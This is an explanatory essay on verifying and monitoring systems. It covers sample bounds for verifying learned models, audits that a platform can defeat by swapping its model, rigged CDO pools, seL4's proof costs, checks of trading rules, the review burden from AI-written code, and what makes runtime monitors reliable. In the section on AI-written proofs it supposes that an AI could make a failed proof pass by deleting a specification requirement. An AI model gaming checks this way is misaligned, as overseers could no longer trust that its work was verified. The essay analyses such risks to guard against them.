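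Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that a verifier needs at least order √d/ε² samples, whatever the class. In their proof, the verifier tries to distinguish two situations, each with d possible inputs. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so no model can be right more than half the time. In the second, each input has one label, yes or no, that is slightly more likely than the other, and a good model would exploit this. A dishonest prover could claim to be in the first situation when it is in the second, and so pass off a useless model as the best available. Seeing an input only once doesn't help the verifier, because it doesn't know which label is more likely for that input, so yes and no are equally likely to appear. It has to see the same inputs repeatedly and, as with shared birthdays in a crowd, repeats start to appear only when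 the number of samples reaches about √d.

Take a class with d = 10,000 and a permitted gap of one percentage point, so that ε = 0.01. Leaving out constant factors, the requirements are:

| Task | Samples needed (order) | With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one model's error rate | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Confirm that a model is nearly the best of its class | at least √d/ε² | at least 1 million |
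| Learn a nearly best model | d/ε² | 100 million |

So verification could take as little as a hundredth of the data that learning takes, but still 100 times as much as measuring the error rate. With d = 1,000,000, both factors rise from 100 to 1,000.

Some classes come close to this minimum. For models that output yes on a union of intervals, Mutreja and Shafer gave a protocol that needs on the order of √d/ε<sup>2.5</sup> samples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) improved this to the optimal √d/ε². The reduction in samples compared with learning is much smaller for unions of k separate rectangles in several dimensions. The paper's verifier for this class needs about k<sup>6/7</sup> samples, times other factors that can be large, so it uses fewer samples than learning only when k is very large.

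Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which they proved that verification needs as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Every model in the class outputs yes for exactly half of all possible inputs and no for the other half. Suppose that the right answer is always yes. Every model is then wrong on half of the inputs, and the best model is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To confirm that a model is nearly the best, the verifier has to find out a great deal about how common the various inputs are. The prover could supply a list of frequencies, but the verifier would have no reason to believe it without checking. The result shows that verification can't save many samples for every class. However, the models in this class were picked at random for the proof, so it doesn't show that any class in practical use behaves this way.

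Requiring a model to be nearly the best in its class also sets a higher standard than most builders meet. Practical training methods usually come with no proof that they find the best model. Mutreja and Shafer therefore propose that the verifier check the more modest claim that a model is about as good as one a named algorithm would have produced. They show that, for some algorithms that use only statistical summaries of the data, checking this claim takes fewer samples than running the algorithm.

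### Stronger provers and competing provers

Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that, if the honest prover need not be efficient, every class has a protocol in which the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples. This doesn't contradict the √d bound, because each input has a single fixed label in their setting, whereas the proof of the bound uses partly random labels. They regard the result as a sign that the framework becomes trivial without the efficiency requirement.

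Efficient provers can still allow large savings for some classes of functions. One such class is functions that depend on only k of their n inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the verifier needs on the order of 2<sup>k</sup> examples, however large n is. For a rule that uses 10 of a million recorded features, that is on the order of 1,000 examples.

A second prover with opposite interests can also help, as in AI debate. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a learner who must choose the more accurate of two models with help from two provers. At least one prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which. Suppose one medical model is wrong once in 10 million cases and the other is wrong twice. Random testing would need tens of millions of labelled cases to tell which is more accurate. Only the cases where the models disagree help the learner choose, but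 the learner can't find them efficiently.

The provers can find these disagreements. One prover states how many there are in total and how many lie in each half of the set of possible inputs. If a count is false, the other prover points to the half where the error lies, and the process repeats on that half until a single input remains, which the learner checks directly. A model that reads 60 bits has about 10<sup>18</sup> possible inputs, but 60 halvings are enough to reach a single one. A similar procedure lets the learner draw random cases from the disagreements. Both provers then give their answers for these cases. If the answers differ, the learner looks up one disputed answer and from then on relies on the prover who got it right.

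The learner therefore consults the ground truth only once. With high probability, the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any ε the learner chooses. According to Canetti and colleagues, a learner with a single prover would need the right answer for almost every possible input to do as well. But the provers' work may grow exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no equally general protocol can avoid this. The protocol also only ranks two models, both of which might be unacceptable, and its guarantee fails if the provers collude.

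### When the owner can adapt the model to the audit

So far the model has stayed the same during and after the check. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask what happens if its owner can change it. In their setting, a regulator audits a web platform by sending inputs and recording the outputs. The platform knows which inputs the regulator used and may replace the model afterwards, but the new model must give the same answers on those inputs because the regulator could send them again. The regulator knows what type of model the platform uses, but not which particular one.

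The regulator wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. It ranges from −1 to 1. An audit is robust if every model that agrees with the recorded answers has nearly the same value. If the platform's type of model can produce any pattern of decisions whatever, the distance between the lowest and highest possible values after the audit is

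2 − (p₁ + p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the fractions of the two groups that the regulator has tested.

For example, suppose each group has 10,000 people and the regulator tests 1,000 from each. The distance is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The platform could approve the same share of both groups during the audit, then switch to a model that keeps its answers for the people tested but approves everyone else in one group and rejects everyone else in the other. The true gap would then be 90 percentage points. To bring the distance below 0.1, the regulator would have to test more than 95% of both groups.

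The formula includes the number of people tested but not who they are. Choosing test cases cleverly, or in response to earlier answers, is therefore no better than choosing them at random in the right proportions, although random sampling isn't a good defence here either. The 18,000-case calculation still gives the error rate of the model that the platform showed during the audit, but it gives no information about the replacement.

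No real model can produce every pattern. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can match any answers on a set of limited size while remaining accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. They also tested four families of simpler models on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 records, auditing 10% of the records in each test. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible left a distance of almost 2, the maximum. On the two larger datasets, linear models left very little. A platform can therefore make itself much easier to audit by agreeing to use a simple model, though possibly losing some accuracy.

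Another remedy is to prevent the switch by making the platform commit to one model in advance, as Freivalds' matrix test requires a commitment. If regulators could later confirm that the platform still used that model, 18,000 cases would again be enough. Regulators could also keep sampling after the formal audit, using inputs that the platform can't distinguish from ordinary traffic. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access.

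### Easy to assemble, infeasible to inspect

Even when everything is on public record, a buyer may be unable to detect that a seller has cheated. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) show this in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, using a simplified version of the securities that contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–09. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pays its holder out of a pool of loans. For example, a pool might contain 100 mortgages worth $1 million each, each with a 10% chance of default, and a security might have first claim on $80 million of the proceeds. The security pays less than the full $80 million only if more than 20 borrowers default, and if defaults are independent, the chance of that is under one in a thousand. Pooling is supposed to protect buyers who know less about the loans than the bank does, because a few more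 bad loans than expected make little difference.

The protection can fail when a bank sells many such securities at once. In the simplified market, loans are grouped into classes, for instance by region and credit score. Some classes are "lemons" whose loans always default, and the rest default half the time. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons. It divides the loans into many pools and sells a security on each one. Each security pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool exceed a threshold.

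Suppose each pool has 100 loans and the threshold is 65 defaults. A pool of ordinary loans has 50 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so only about one such pool in a thousand exceeds 65. If the bank scatters the lemons at random, each pool gets a few and still rarely exceeds the threshold. But if it puts 30 lemons into one pool, the average rises to 65 and the security fails about 45% of the time. The bank can overload a chosen set of pools this way and leave the others slightly better than expected. Arora and colleagues call the overloaded set a "boobytrap".

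Every buyer can see which loans are in which pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every group of classes that might be the lemons to see whether any group appears suspiciously often in the same set of pools. A random allocation would almost never produce such a cluster, so finding none would show that the bank hadn't rigged the allocation. But with 1,000 classes and 100 suspected lemons, there are more than 10<sup>139</sup> groups to check. A faster method would have to find a hidden dense subgraph, an unusually tightly connected part of a large random network, and computer scientists believe that no feasible method exists. If they are right, the bank can plant a cluster with very little work, and no buyer with realistic computing power can tell the rigged allocation from an honest one.

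Rigging is easier to detect after the loans default, because buyers then learn which loans failed and that the securities paid less than they should have. In some versions of the model, though, buyers still couldn't prove that the bank had rigged the pools. An honest bank would also have trouble proving that it hadn't, because there is no known simple way to prove that a network contains no dense cluster, just as there is none to prove that no valid exam timetable exists. Arora and colleagues found designs for securities that resist tampering in their simple setting, but the bank has to choose one before it sells anything.

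The argument depends on an unproved conjecture about random networks. A magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes this as a more specialised assumption than P ≠ NP. Cryptographic results show more generally that a builder can plant some flaws that no checker with feasible computing power could detect.

### Ordinary systems and cooperative builders

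Most of these results concern the worst case. Rice's theorem guarantees that any general checking procedure fails on some program, and the √d bound guarantees that a verifier with less data fails on some distribution of cases. Neither indicates how often such programs or distributions arise. Operations researchers routinely solve large scheduling problems of types that are intractable in the worst case. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* relays this point from the researcher Mike Trick, who was responding to the derivatives result, but adds that the result doesn't depend on worst-case difficulty. The result relies on a conjecture about random networks, so a buyer can't expect typical cases to be easy. Arora and colleagues expect that historical data would rarely settle whether real banks ever rigged pools in this way.

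The difficulty of verification also depends on the standard of proof. Few users need to know that a model is nearly the best of its class. A hospital that requires an error rate of at most 5% only has to measure that rate. The sample bounds also leave out most of what a real check requires. They cover only the amount of data the verifier needs, but a verifier may have plenty of data and too little computing time or skilled labour. Bun and colleagues, for instance, don't try to limit the prover's work or the length of the messages in their general protocols.

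A cooperative builder can avoid several of the worst cases. A programmer can write code in a form that a checking tool can handle, a platform can commit to one model before the audit, and a bank could let a public lottery assign loans to pools. Builders have to take all of these steps before the check, and some before the system exists. An honest bank that has already chosen its pools privately may be unable to show buyers that it didn't cheat, even if it opens all its records to them.

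## What has verifying software cost in practice?

Some programmers have designed software from the start so that they could prove it correct, and the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel, recorded how much work the proof took. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. The designers kept seL4 small, at 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe what they believe was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification says.

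### What the seL4 team proved

The team wrote an abstract specification, which states what every call to the kernel must do but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, while the C code uses queues to pick a particular one. A more detailed specification, between the abstract one and the C code, contains the data structures and algorithms. The team translated it automatically from a prototype written in the programming language Haskell.

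The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step the detailed specification allows, and that every step in the detailed specification matches one the abstract specification allows. The C code can therefore do only what the abstract specification permits, even when malicious programs run on the kernel. So the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an infinite loop, and can't be subverted by badly formed requests.

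Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every kernel call. For example, any reference the kernel might follow must lead to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and each had to hold for the whole kernel, not only for the code that used it.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could verify every program, so people wrote the proof for the seL4 kernel by hand and a program called Isabelle checked it. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof has 200,000 lines and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. That is about 27 lines of proof for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covers.

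The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions) were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the machine instructions match the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

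### How much work it took

Designing and coding seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, about nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. The ratio of checking to building depends on which of these figures we use:

| What the checking figure counts | Checking | Building | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the proof work, including new tools | 20 person-years | 2.2 person-years | 9 |
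| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years | 2.2 person-years | 5 |
| The team's forecast for a similar new kernel, reusing the tools | 6 person-years | about 2 person-years | 3 |

The figure for building seL4 is unusually low. A comparable kernel took another team about six person-years, and a standard formula for estimating software costs gives four for seL4. Klein and colleagues think the Haskell prototype saved them work. If building the kernel had taken four person-years, the proof specific to seL4 would have taken just under three times as much work.

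Some of the proof work also replaced later debugging. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had turned up 16 defects in it. The proof revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or created security holes. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

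Conventional security certification, the alternative to proof for high-security software, is also expensive. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for a demanding level of certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million, and they argue that it would have given far less assurance than the proof did.

### What changes cost

A proof applies only to the code it was written for, so every change to the kernel needs more proof work. The team found that for small optimisations, this work was roughly proportional to the size of the change. They also added a new system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) that combined several existing ones. Designing and coding it took a day, and verifying it took less than a week.

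Changes that affected many parts of the kernel took far more work. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several person-months to build and one and a half to two person-years to verify. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. The amount of code changed is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify the code again.

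The team also restricted the kernel's design to make it easier to verify. The kernel runs on a single processor, mostly ignores interrupts while it is working, and avoids several features of C. These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, though the team hadn't yet verified the fast version. The ratio would probably be much higher for a team verifying an existing kernel written without these restrictions.

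### Verifying the rules of a trading venue

Verifying a set of rules can take much less work than verifying the software that implements them. In 2017, Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich argued for formally verifying financial algorithms, for which they had developed a tool called Imandra (*Double Auctions*, 2024). One of their main examples was the bank UBS's dark pool, a private trading venue that doesn't display its orders. In January 2015, UBS agreed to pay more than $14 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over the pool. Among other things, UBS had let some customers get ahead in the queue by pricing orders in fractions of a cent.

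In June 2015, UBS filed a description of the pool's rules with the SEC. In a worked example, Imandra, the company that sells the tool, turns the rules for ranking orders into a formal model. The model defines an order as a record of its price, quantity, time of arrival and other details, and the ranking rules as a function that returns whether one of any two orders ranks above the other. A queue makes sense only if this ranking is transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The user asks the tool to prove this for all possible orders, and the tool returns either a proof or a counterexample.

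It took 0.04 seconds to find a counterexample. The pool accepted firm orders and also "conditional indications", which are expressions of interest that the customer has to confirm. Suppose three customers want to buy at the same price:

- A is a firm order for 100 shares that arrives at 10:00:01.
- B is a conditional indication for 900 shares that also arrives at 10:00:01.
- C is a conditional indication for 500 shares that arrives at 10:00:00.

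A ranks above B because they arrived at the same time and A is a firm order. B ranks above C because both are conditional indications and B is larger. But C ranks above A because it arrived earlier. No queue can satisfy all three rules, although someone could read each one separately and find nothing wrong with it. Which customer trades first would therefore depend on details of the software that aren't in the filing.

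The result applies to Imandra's reading of the filing, not to the software that UBS ran. A programmer at UBS may have noticed the problem and handled it sensibly, or may have ranked the two kinds of order in separate queues. The model is only a few hundred lines long, and proving that the live system followed it would take much more work. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) reports that software at the exchange NYSE Arca didn't follow the exchange's own rules and failed to execute some orders that it should have.

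An auditor can look for such failures without seeing the exchange's code. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) deals with auctions in which an exchange collects buy and sell orders and then matches them all at once. It proves that the matching rules determine how much each order should trade, so an auditor can run a verified matching program on the exchange's orders and compare the results with the actual trades. Any difference in the quantities reveals a violation. The researchers ran their program this way on real data from an exchange.

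The proofs behind a later version, described in *Double Auctions*, are about 9,000 lines long. They only need to be written once, and each check afterwards takes only computing time. The later version cut the number of steps for n orders from roughly n² to n log n, so a million orders take about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) provides fast checkers for continuous trading, where the exchange matches orders as they arrive.

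All of this is possible because matching rules are exact or nearly exact. Even here, *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* points out that regulators' guidelines are usually incomplete as specifications and that nobody has shown they are consistent with each other. Regulators usually require trading firms to test their algorithms, not to prove them correct.

### When AI writes the code

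Most software never gets a formal proof. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Review takes much less work than a proof, but a person has to check every change, and AI has made changes much quicker to write.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, though they are less sure of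 the size of the effect than of its direction.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. They also got longer, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines. The company relied increasingly on automatic review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
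| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People didn't do less checking in total. If the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of that larger number received a written comment, the number with comments rose by about two-thirds. But the typical reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, and spent the extra effort approving changes without comment.

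Quality did not obviously drop. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. This is weak evidence that less human review did no harm. A reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, and He and colleagues had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied only one company, which had unusually generous budgets for AI tools.

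Open-source projects show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

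AI tools can help reviewers too, but their output also needs checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether AI tools' comments were valid.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code produced with AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. These developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app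 marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages of the work that still depend on people, including review, deciding what to build and preparing a product for launch. The study doesn't separate these stages, so it doesn't show that checking alone accounts for the gap between 180% and 30%. It does suggest that when writing code takes less effort, checking and other human tasks make up a larger share of the work.

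### When AI writes the proofs

AI could also write the proofs, so reviewers wouldn't have to read the code. A machine-checked proof is a certificate, like the exam timetable, so nobody would have to trust the AI system or read 3,500 pages of its work. If AI could have done all the proof work specific to seL4, computing time would have replaced 11 person-years of skilled labour.

In 2025, AI models could write many short programs and prove that they met their specifications. That September, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested models on a collection of 12,504 formal specifications, each of which required both a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and on 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. When the program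 already existed and the model only had to complete a Dafny proof, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Newer models probably do better. But these programs were far smaller than seL4, where most of the work went into invariants that connect distant parts of the code. The models also didn't have to write the specifications. Verina, another set of tests from 2025, required models to write specifications as well. The best model got only about half of them right, meaning the specification allowed every correct result and ruled out every wrong one.

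A proof doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that its output must be in order. An AI system could easily prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a trading algorithm that never trades provably meets a requirement never to hold more than 1,000 units.

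Klein and colleagues accept that their proof can't show that the specification describes what users want. They argue that the specification is at least easier to examine, because it is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Writing the specification took about four person-months, roughly 15% of the time it took to design and code the kernel. Even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to write the specification, and someone else would have to read it.

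If AI made proofs easy to produce, it might also remove a useful check on the specification. The seL4 verification team found mistakes in the specifications because they had to work out why proofs failed, and they then discussed changes with the designers. An AI system free to edit the specification could make a failed proof succeed by deleting the requirement that made it fail. To prevent this, people would have to lock the specification in advance or review every change to it.

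A more basic problem with verifying neural networks is that they seldom have a full specification. The designers of seL4 could write down what each system call should do, but nobody can mathematically define all the images that contain a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network on examples instead. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change the network's answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

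A trading firm whose algorithm is a neural network has the same difficulty. It could prove that its inventory limiter works. But without an exact definition of a sensible price, it would have to judge the network's prices by testing them on past data and watching them in use.

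## Under what conditions is an automatic monitor reliable?

A trading firm that can't prove its algorithm's prices are sensible can still use software to check the orders and block or report bad ones. How reliable such a monitor is depends on seven conditions, which concern the monitor, the system it watches, or the people who receive its alarms.

### The violation can be stated and shows up in the data

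Runtime verification has an exact theory of which rules a monitor can check. It treats a system's behaviour as a possibly endless sequence of events, of which the monitor has only a finite record. A *safety property* is a rule whose every violation shows up in some finite record. "Never hold more than 1,000 units" is a safety property because once a trade takes the holding to 1,001, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) also describes the opposite kind of rule, a guarantee property, which a finite record can confirm. For example, a single trade confirms "The algorithm trades at least once", but no finite record can refute it.

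The rule "Every request is eventually answered" is neither a safety property nor a guarantee property. No finite record can refute it, just as none can refute the rule that every order eventually executes or gets cancelled. No finite record can confirm it either, because a later request may go unanswered. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a property *monitorable* if every finite record could continue in a way that leads to a definite verdict. All safety and guarantee properties are monitorable, but the rule about requests isn't. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), neither are most other rules that require something good to happen eventually. Adding a deadline makes such a rule checkable by turning it into a safety property.

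A monitorable rule may still never produce a verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that a monitor for a safety property can report a violation or an inconclusive result, but never compliance. The paper adds that knowing how the system works can make more rules monitorable. For example, suppose a server handles requests strictly in order and never goes back. If it answers request 8 while request 7 is still open, the monitor can conclude that request 7 will never be answered.

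The record must also contain the relevant facts. Order records don't show intent, so a monitor for spoofing must use a substitute, such as the quick cancellations that Brogaard and colleagues counted. If the substitute is poor, the monitor may report no violations even when there are many. The firm can test for this by planting known violations in the data and counting how many the monitor flags.

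### The monitor's data do not depend on the watched system's honesty

Suppose the order limiter gets its figure for the firm's current holding from the trading algorithm. If a bug makes the algorithm overlook half its purchases, the limiter will use the same wrong figure and approve orders that break the limit. A limiter that calculates the holding from the exchange's own trade confirmations is safe from both this bug and an algorithm that misreports the holding on purpose.

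The monitor also needs to keep running when the watched system fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) discusses control systems in which a monitor and a backup controller share a computer with the software they protect against. The safety guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so a fault that crashes the shared operating system can also disable the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the monitor and the backup on a separate chip.

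A crashed monitor raises no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong, so engineers often make monitors send a regular signal and treat a missing signal as an alarm. Wrong data are harder to notice than a crash. A trading firm can compare its limiter's figures with the exchange's records at the end of each day, but by then the algorithm may have been over its limit for hours. Some facts, such as why a program sent an order, may be recorded only inside the watched system, with no outside record to check them against.

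### The check is simpler than the task

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have a standard way to use software that they can't fully verify. The *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

- A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well but may be too complicated to verify.
- A safety controller performs less well, but is simple enough to verify.
- A decision module checks whether the machine will stay within safe limits if it follows the complex controller's next command. If not, it hands control to the safety controller.

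In a run time assurance design, only the safety controller and the decision module have to be correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these designs, gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up. The monitor therefore only has to work out whether that manoeuvre would still clear the terrain, and doesn't have to judge how well the pilot is flying.

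Even the safety controller doesn't always need to be proved correct in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. The system keeps a backup plan that has already passed the check, and accepts a new command only if a checked plan will still be available afterwards. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. The proof that it prevents collisions assumes that the monitor's equations describe the real aircraft accurately enough.

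Designers of self-driving vehicles use a similar arrangement called *doer/checker*. The doer plans a path, and the checker blocks it if it is unsafe. Checking that a path stays at least 1.5 metres from every pedestrian is simple geometry once the checker knows where the pedestrians are, but finding them in camera images is one of the hardest parts of driving. If the checker takes the positions from the doer, it will miss every pedestrian that the doer misses. If it finds them itself, it needs a vision system about as good as the doer's, and the engineers have two systems they can't fully verify.

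One option is to simplify the checker's task, for example by using radar to check only whether anything solid is in the car's path. This would catch some of the doer's worst mistakes, but the checker couldn't predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. If its designers made it brake for every child near a road, the car would be almost unusable in a city. A checker that is too crude for its task will either miss hazards or intervene too often, and each refinement that fixes this makes the checker harder to verify.

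### The monitor's mistakes are independent of the system's

If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and its monitor misses one error in 100, one decision in 100,000 should be an undetected error. This calculation assumes the system's errors are no harder to detect than the ones used to test the monitor. If the monitor misses half the errors the system actually makes, the rate is one in 2,000, or 50 times as high.

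Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

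The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. The paper's statistics imply that, if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from California failed on all of those too. Given their individual failure rates, two independent versions would be expected to fail together on fewer than one test.

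Comparing outputs would still have revealed some of these joint failures, because two programs can give different wrong answers. But many of the underlying mistakes were the same. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its figures. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults found affected at least two versions. The researchers didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places.

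Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion because they had tested only one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Their result shows that using several versions may help less than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that the critics had misdescribed it. In a follow-up study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent shared failures.

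Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish that the most reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Checking that directly would take more than a million years of running time.

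N-version programming has become topical again because AI models can now write extra versions of a program very cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to the method. But cheaper versions aren't necessarily more independent, and AI models also share errors. A firm should therefore test its monitor on mistakes that the watched system has actually made.

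### There is time to act and a safe fallback

Railways have an unusually good fallback, because a stopped train is usually safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish signalling system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The monitor didn't have to identify which program was right. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the control system disconnected. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing the aircraft without it.

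Stopping is less safe for a trading algorithm. A *kill function* cancels all its open orders at once, but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought. If prices are falling, someone has to decide quickly whether to hold the position or sell it at a loss, while the algorithm that normally manages it is switched off.

The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the checker takes half a second to recognise a hazard, the car travels another 15 metres before braking, so the checker must be able to detect hazards at least 90 metres away. A correct alarm raised 60 metres from the hazard would reduce the damage but not prevent the crash.

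The delay is usually longer if a person has to respond. An algorithm that sends a million orders in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day averages about 43 a second. A supervisor who takes 30 seconds to read an alert and press the button lets through about 1,300 more orders. An automatic response avoids this delay, but then nobody checks for a false alarm before the fallback starts. Firms can time the whole process by rehearsing it.

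### False alarms are rare enough for the base rate

Suppose a monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate checks 10 million orders a day, of which 100 are abusive. It flags 99 of the abusive orders and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its roughly 10,100 alerts are true. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 1,700 hours to review one day's alerts.

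In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are true is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Half the alerts are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so that f = dp/(1 − p). With p = 0.00001 and d = 0.99, f ≈ 0.0000099, or about one in 100,000. The monitor's false alarm rate is 100 times higher than this, so fewer than half of its alerts are true.

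| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert a day, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

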